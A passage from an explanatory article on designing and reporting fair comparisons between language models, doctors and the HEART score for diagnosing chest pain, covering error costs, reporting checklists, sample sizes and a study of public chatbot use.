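| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 110 | 490 | 1,090 |
| Doctors | 280 | 470 | 770 |
| HEART | 454 | 530 | 650 |

The model does the least harm if *k* is below 18, the doctors if *k* is between 18 and 30, and HEART if *k* is above 30. Researchers who report only accuracy have in effect set *k* to 1.

The problem also occurs with real patients. *Prediction of major adverse cardiovascular events with two risk scales* followed 249 people, 26 of whom had a cardiac event. With a cut-off of 4, HEART missed none of the events and was 54% accurate. Raising the cut-off to 7 increased its accuracy to 91%, close to the 90% that sending everybody home would have achieved, but it then missed 13 of the 26 events.

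A count of errors can mislead in the same way. *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain* (Lutz, Teigman and colleagues, 2026) compared AI recommendations for 31 cases with a doctor's reading of hospital policy. Without the policy, GPT-5.5 recommended too much care 22 times and too little 3 times. For systems with access to policy or medical literature that tended to recommend too little care, the researchers report 6 recommendations of too much care and 14 of too little. Those systems made fewer errors in total but more of the kind that could send home a patient who is having a heart attack.

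### Comparing at equal sensitivity

The invented model's 80% sensitivity doesn't prove that it is bad at recognising heart attacks. It may rank patients well but admit only those with a very high risk. If the model and the doctors rate each patient's risk from 0 to 100, researchers can lower the threshold for admission until each catches 96 of the 100 heart attacks, as HEART does. The results might then be:

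| | Heart attacks caught | Unnecessary admissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 96 | 380 |
| HEART | 96 | 450 |
| Doctors | 96 | 500 |

Now the model is best, because it catches as many heart attacks with the fewest unnecessary admissions. The result could have gone against the model if the 16 additional heart attacks had been in patients it had rated as nearly free of risk.

HEART is a convenient starting point because, with only eleven possible totals, its sensitivity can't be adjusted finely. Doctors can give a rating instead of a yes or no, as they did in the study of the ECG algorithm. If they give only a yes or no, researchers can still adjust the model to match the doctors' sensitivity. Researchers should set the threshold on one group of patients and test it on another, since a threshold chosen on the test patients will fit them unusually well.

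The target should reflect what doctors consider safe. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* cites a commonly accepted limit of less than 1% for missed events. In the first invented comparison, HEART would meet this limit, with 4 heart attacks among the 454 people sent home (0.9%). The doctors would exceed it, with 10 among 640 (1.6%), and so would the model, with 20 among 830 (2.4%).

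Such comparisons need a sample in which many patients have the event. With 26 events, HEART's measured sensitivity of 100% had a confidence interval from 87.8% to 100%, too wide to distinguish a safe rule from one that misses a tenth of heart attacks. With 400 events, an interval around 96% would extend about two points each way. Wang and colleagues had more than 5,000 patients with an acute coronary syndrome. Where the hospitals' records include ECG and troponin results, researchers could calculate HEART scores for the same patients and add HEART to the comparison, as long as the model and the doctors got those results too.

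## How to design and report a fair comparison

No study described so far is large or clean enough to settle whether language models diagnose better than doctors. Two teams pooled earlier studies in reviews published in 2025, and both found that experienced doctors did better than the models. But the studies they pooled differ too much for an average to settle the question either.

### The pooled record

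*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies from June 2018 to June 2024. The models averaged 52.1% accuracy. Doctors scored 9.9 points higher (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 22.0), a difference that could be due to chance. Fully trained doctors scored 15.8 points higher than the models (4.4 to 27.1), while trainees were about level with them.

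Doctors took the test in only 17 of the 83 studies. The other 66 contribute to the models' average but not to the doctors', which can reverse a result. In this invented example, the model is five points better than the doctors on both kinds of cases:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average over all studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 90% in 20 studies | 50% in 60 studies | 60% |
| Doctors | 85% in 12 studies | 45% in 4 studies | 75% |

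The doctors appear 15 points better because researchers mostly tested them on easy cases. Takita and colleagues adjusted for specialty, type of task and a few other features, but not for how hard the cases were.

The review rated 63 of its studies (76%) at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or a model might have trained on the cases. Its results changed little when it included only the low-risk studies. This offers limited reassurance, because the rating tool covers the patients, the information used, the outcomes and the analysis, but not whether the doctors were tested fairly. The review also classes the doctors in the Munich study as experts, although three of the four were trainees. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* notes that most of the pooled studies did not report their prompts in a standard way, so the review could not separate well-instructed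 models from badly instructed ones.

Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, included only studies that tested both models and clinicians. They found 30, with 4,762 cases and at least 193 clinicians, some of them nurses. The clinicians were more accurate in 20 studies and the models in 10. Where a study had tested several models, they counted only the best one, which favours the models. But most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the clinicians' lead is weak evidence about current models.

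Shan and colleagues could pool only 18 of the studies. Their I², the share of the variation between results that chance would not explain, was 77%. Three studies by the same Japanese team, all with hospital generalists, illustrate how much the results varied:

| Cases | Model | Model's first diagnosis correct | Doctors' first diagnosis correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 vignettes of common complaints | GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 93.3% |
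| 82 published and newly written cases | Google's Bard | 40.2% | 64.6% |
| 52 vignettes from complex published cases | GPT-4 | 60% | 50% |

The doctors outscored the model by 40 percentage points in the first study and trailed it by 10 in the last. Averaging the two gives the doctors a 15-point lead, which doesn't match the result of either study. Both the model and the cases changed between the studies, but the doctors' score fell from 93.3% to 50%, which suggests that the cases mattered a great deal.

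### What researchers have to report

Two reporting guidelines published in 2025 would at least make such differences visible. Sounderajah and colleagues wrote STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy, according to the EQUATOR Network's entry for *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers any healthcare study that develops or tests a language model, and lists 19 main items with 50 subitems.

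Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* bear on comparisons with doctors. Researchers have to report:

- whether they took patients consecutively, at random or for convenience
- why they chose the reference standard, and whether the people applying it knew the AI's result
- what they did with unclear results
- which other diseases the patients without the target disease had
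- whether the case mix matches that of the intended patients
- how they decided on the sample size

TRIPOD-LLM adds requirements to report the model's version and last training date, the dates of the oldest and newest test material, the prompts and settings, the markers' qualifications, and how closely the markers agreed with each other. For commercial models, it also requires the date on which the researchers ran them.

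The STARD-AI checklist has no item on the doctors being compared with the model, and TRIPOD-LLM has only a general item on how researchers compared the model with humans or other standards. A study could satisfy the wording of both checklists without stating whether the doctors could use a textbook. TRIPOD-LLM requires a statement about registration and a protocol only for studies in healthcare settings, so most vignette studies are exempt.

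Good reporting doesn't repair a bad design, and Gallifant and colleagues state that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality. A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting either. One research team filled in the STARD-AI checklist but left the entries for sample size, registration, protocol and funding blank. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine, found that researchers often left out details of the models and prompts.

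### Recommendations on human baselines

Research on AI evaluation outside medicine offers more guidance on reporting the human side of a comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires researchers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Researchers also have to report any difference between the human test and the AI test. If they have no human baseline, they have to explain why.

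Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend giving people and machines the same or closely matched trials. They also advise researchers to pilot the test, vary the order of the trials, avoid tiring people unnecessarily, recruit participants from outside the research team, and report how much individuals differed. They cite a claim of better-than-human image classification that was based on one person's performance. In medicine, three of the 30 studies in Shan and colleagues' review also compared the model with only one clinician.

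The way researchers administer a test can also make a human baseline misleading. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on the distinction between performance, which a test records, and competence, which it is supposed to reveal. A good doctor who types slowly may score low on a timed chat. Researchers seldom publish enough detail for readers to check for this. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one gave a time limit for participants.

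### A protocol for a model, doctors and a guideline

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model, emergency doctors or the HEART score best identifies which patients with chest pain can go home. They should enrol every consenting adult who comes to several emergency departments with chest pain during a set period, including the many who turn out to have indigestion or a strained muscle. None of the hospitals should have supplied records for the model's training.

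A nurse records each patient's account in a file, in the patient's own words, along with earlier illnesses, vital signs, the ECG and the first troponin result. The file closes before any doctor writes an assessment, so it contains no doctor's reasoning that could influence the model's answer. The model and the comparison doctors each read this file and give a risk from 0 to 100, a decision to admit or discharge, and at most three diagnoses. Two other clinicians calculate the HEART score from the same file.

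A written file suits a language model better than it suits doctors, who are used to seeing the patient. The treating doctors should therefore record their decisions at the bedside as a second physician baseline. Comparing these with the decisions of doctors who only read the file would give an idea of how much the written format lowers doctors' accuracy.

The reference standard is a heart attack or cardiac death within 30 days. A panel decides whether either occurred from later tests and follow-up of every patient, including those who went home. The panel doesn't see the HEART scores or anyone's answers, and the treating doctors don't see the model's advice, because it could change whom they test. The researchers can repeat the analysis without HEART's troponin item to check how much its overlap with the diagnosis matters.

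The doctors may use their usual reference works, but not a language model, and should have about as much time as they would at work. Many of them would normally calculate the HEART score, so they give their own estimate first and may revise it after calculating the score. The model gets the same guidelines.

The study needs dozens of doctors, not just the eight in the Warsaw test. The researchers should draw them at random from staff lists, record who declines, and give each participant a practice session.

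In a fair comparison, researchers fix the exact model version and write the prompt using separate practice cases. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that the same model can give different answers to the same input, so they run each case perhaps five times. They report the average result, not the best run, and how often the decision changed, but don't count repeated runs as additional patients.

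A computer can score the decision to admit or discharge, but the diagnoses and any treatment plan need markers, who should see all the answers in random order and in the same plain format. A language model can help with the marking, but doctors should check a sample. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses*, GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' marking in 966 of 1,176 cases (82%), while two physicians agreed with each other in 88.8%. GPT-4's kappa with the physicians was lowest, at 0.47, for the lists it wrote. That could reflect bias towards its own answers, but kappa also falls when nearly all the answers are good.

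The rubric should deduct points for harmful steps. Suppose a long plan contains 12 useful steps and three harmful ones, such as a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, while a short plan contains eight useful steps and no harmful ones. If each useful step earns one point and nothing is deducted, the long plan wins by 12 to 8. Deducting two points for each harmful step makes the short plan win by 8 to 6. Two points may still be too few for a step that could kill someone. Because the size of the deductions can change which plan wins, the panel should set them before it sees any answers. It should also distinguish dangerous steps from unnecessary ones, or a doctor who orders one extra blood test will lose as many points as one who prescribes a dangerous drug.

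All these decisions belong in an analysis plan that the researchers register before they run the model on the test cases. The plan should specify one main outcome, the smallest difference that would matter to patients, and the relative weight of a missed heart attack and an unnecessary admission. It should also state how the researchers will handle cases where the model crashes or a doctor skips the case. Otherwise a team can choose the run, threshold or outcome that gives the most favourable result, perhaps without realising it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting AI evaluations, also includes an analysis plan, along with a pilot and quality control for the judges.

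### How many cases

When the model and the doctors judge the same cases, the required number of cases depends on how often only one of them is right. If *a* is the share of cases in which only the model is right and *b* the share in which only the doctor is right, the usual approximation is:

n = [1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means that four in five such studies would detect a true difference of this size. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%:

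n = [1.96 × 0.548 + 0.84 × 0.539]² / 0.01 ≈ 233

In 233 cases, the researchers would expect only the model to be right in about 47 and only the doctor to be right in about 23. If the model's accuracy were 80% and the doctors' 70%, a study that gave them different patients would need about 293 patients for each, or 586 in total.

The last two rows of this table use Nkansah and colleagues' results from the Warsaw test.

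| | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-point lead, little disagreement | 15% | 5% | about 155 |
| Ten-point lead, more disagreement | 20% | 10% | about 233 |
| Ten-point lead, much disagreement | 30% | 20% | about 390 |
| Doctorina and Claude Opus 5 | 15.3% (23 cases) | 7.3% (11 cases) | about 276 |
| Doctorina and Kimi K3 | 11.3% (17 cases) | 8.0% (12 cases) | about 1,360 |

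If Doctorina's true lead over Kimi is as small as it appeared, 150 cases were far too few to establish it.

A three-way study involves three pairwise comparisons, so the researchers should use a stricter significance level for each. Dividing the 5% level by three raises the number of cases needed from 233 to about 311.

For chest pain, sensitivity is the more important measure, and only patients with heart attacks count towards it. If one patient in ten has a heart attack, a study needs about 2,330 patients to include 233 heart attacks. The model and the HEART score can assess all of them. The doctors could judge all 233 heart attacks and a random sample of, say, 467 other patients, which would give 35 doctors 20 cases each. The analysis would then weight the sampled patients to represent all the patients without heart attacks. However, a third of the doctors' cases would be heart attacks,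 and doctors who notice this may become more cautious than usual.

Cases judged by the same doctor are also not fully independent. If each doctor judges about seven heart attacks, and the correlation between one doctor's results is 0.05, the study would need roughly 300 heart attacks instead of 233.

### Which way the design moves the result

The table lists choices made in the earlier studies and how each usually affects the model's score or its lead over the doctors.

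| Design choice | Example | Usual effect on the model's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors can't look anything up | Microsoft's preprint, Warsaw test | Raises its lead |
| Generalists get cases that specialists would handle | Microsoft's test | Raises its lead |
| The model may have trained on the cases | Journal puzzles, MSD Manual vignettes | Raises it |
| Every patient has a disease to find | Microsoft's test, Munich study | Raises it, since false alarms go uncounted |
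| Cases are rarer or harder than usual | Journal puzzles | Either way: lowers the score but can raise the lead |
| Researchers can use only older or weaker models | Munich study | Lowers it |
| The model has to ask for information | Munich study | Usually lowers its score |
| Good suggestions earn points and bad ones cost nothing | Brodeur and colleagues' management cases | Raises it |
| One mistake fails the whole answer | Rao and colleagues | Lowers its score |
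| Doctors' scores come from an earlier study | Brodeur and colleagues | Either way |
| Simulated patients answer clearly | Warsaw test | Raises it |
| The developer chooses the run and the rivals' prompts | Warsaw test | Raises the developer's product |
| The treating doctor's diagnosis is the answer key | Doctronic, K Health | Either way: lowers it if errors are independent, raises it if the doctor follows the advice |
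| Missed conditions can be excused as impossible to infer | Sarvari and Al-fagih | Raises it |
| The model has to answer with one letter | ChatGPT Health test | Either way |
| The model can search the guidelines behind the answer key | AMIE | Raises it |
| The guideline is outdated or foreign | AMIE | Either way |
| A risk score replaces patients' outcomes | Heston and Lewis | Either way: exact agreement understates a better model, correlation hides errors |

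Counting the rows in each direction would not reveal whether a study favours the model, because the effects differ so much in size.

### When people use the model

In the chest pain protocol, a nurse prepares the file and researchers read the model's answer, but a person at home has to decide what to type and what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

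In a study by Bean and colleagues, three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

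| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

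People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost both from participant to model and from model to participant. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, though in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only about a third were relevant, and the participants were hardly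 better at picking out the right ones.

The fall in accuracy from about 95% for the models alone to below 34.5% for participants using them probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more when it answered alone had more chances to be right. Comparing choices of level of care avoids this problem, because everyone had to choose one of five options. On that measure, the models averaged 56.3% alone, and participants who used them scored below 44.2%.

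Bean and colleagues registered their plan in advance and disclosed departures from it, such as replacing 98 participants after a technical fault. But the participants were not ill, and people who are frightened or in pain may describe their symptoms better or worse than they did. The trial also ran in 2024, with models that are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher score on written cases would not establish that they do.

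Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people in this kind of test. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people, and they succeeded in different scenarios. A test with scripted patients can therefore measure whether a model asks for a missing glucose reading, but not whether a worried parent will understand the answer and act on it.

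The trial had no group that talked to a doctor, so we don't know how much of the loss is specific to chatbots. Patients also give doctors incomplete stories and ignore their advice. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to a chatbot, a telephone call with a doctor or nurse, or their usual sources, and score what they then decide to do. Doctors who use a model need a similar test, because doctors with GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial scored well below GPT-4 alone. Vasey and colleagues' reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI (2022) covers the next stage, when researchers try a system with a small number of real patients and study how staff use it before starting a large trial.
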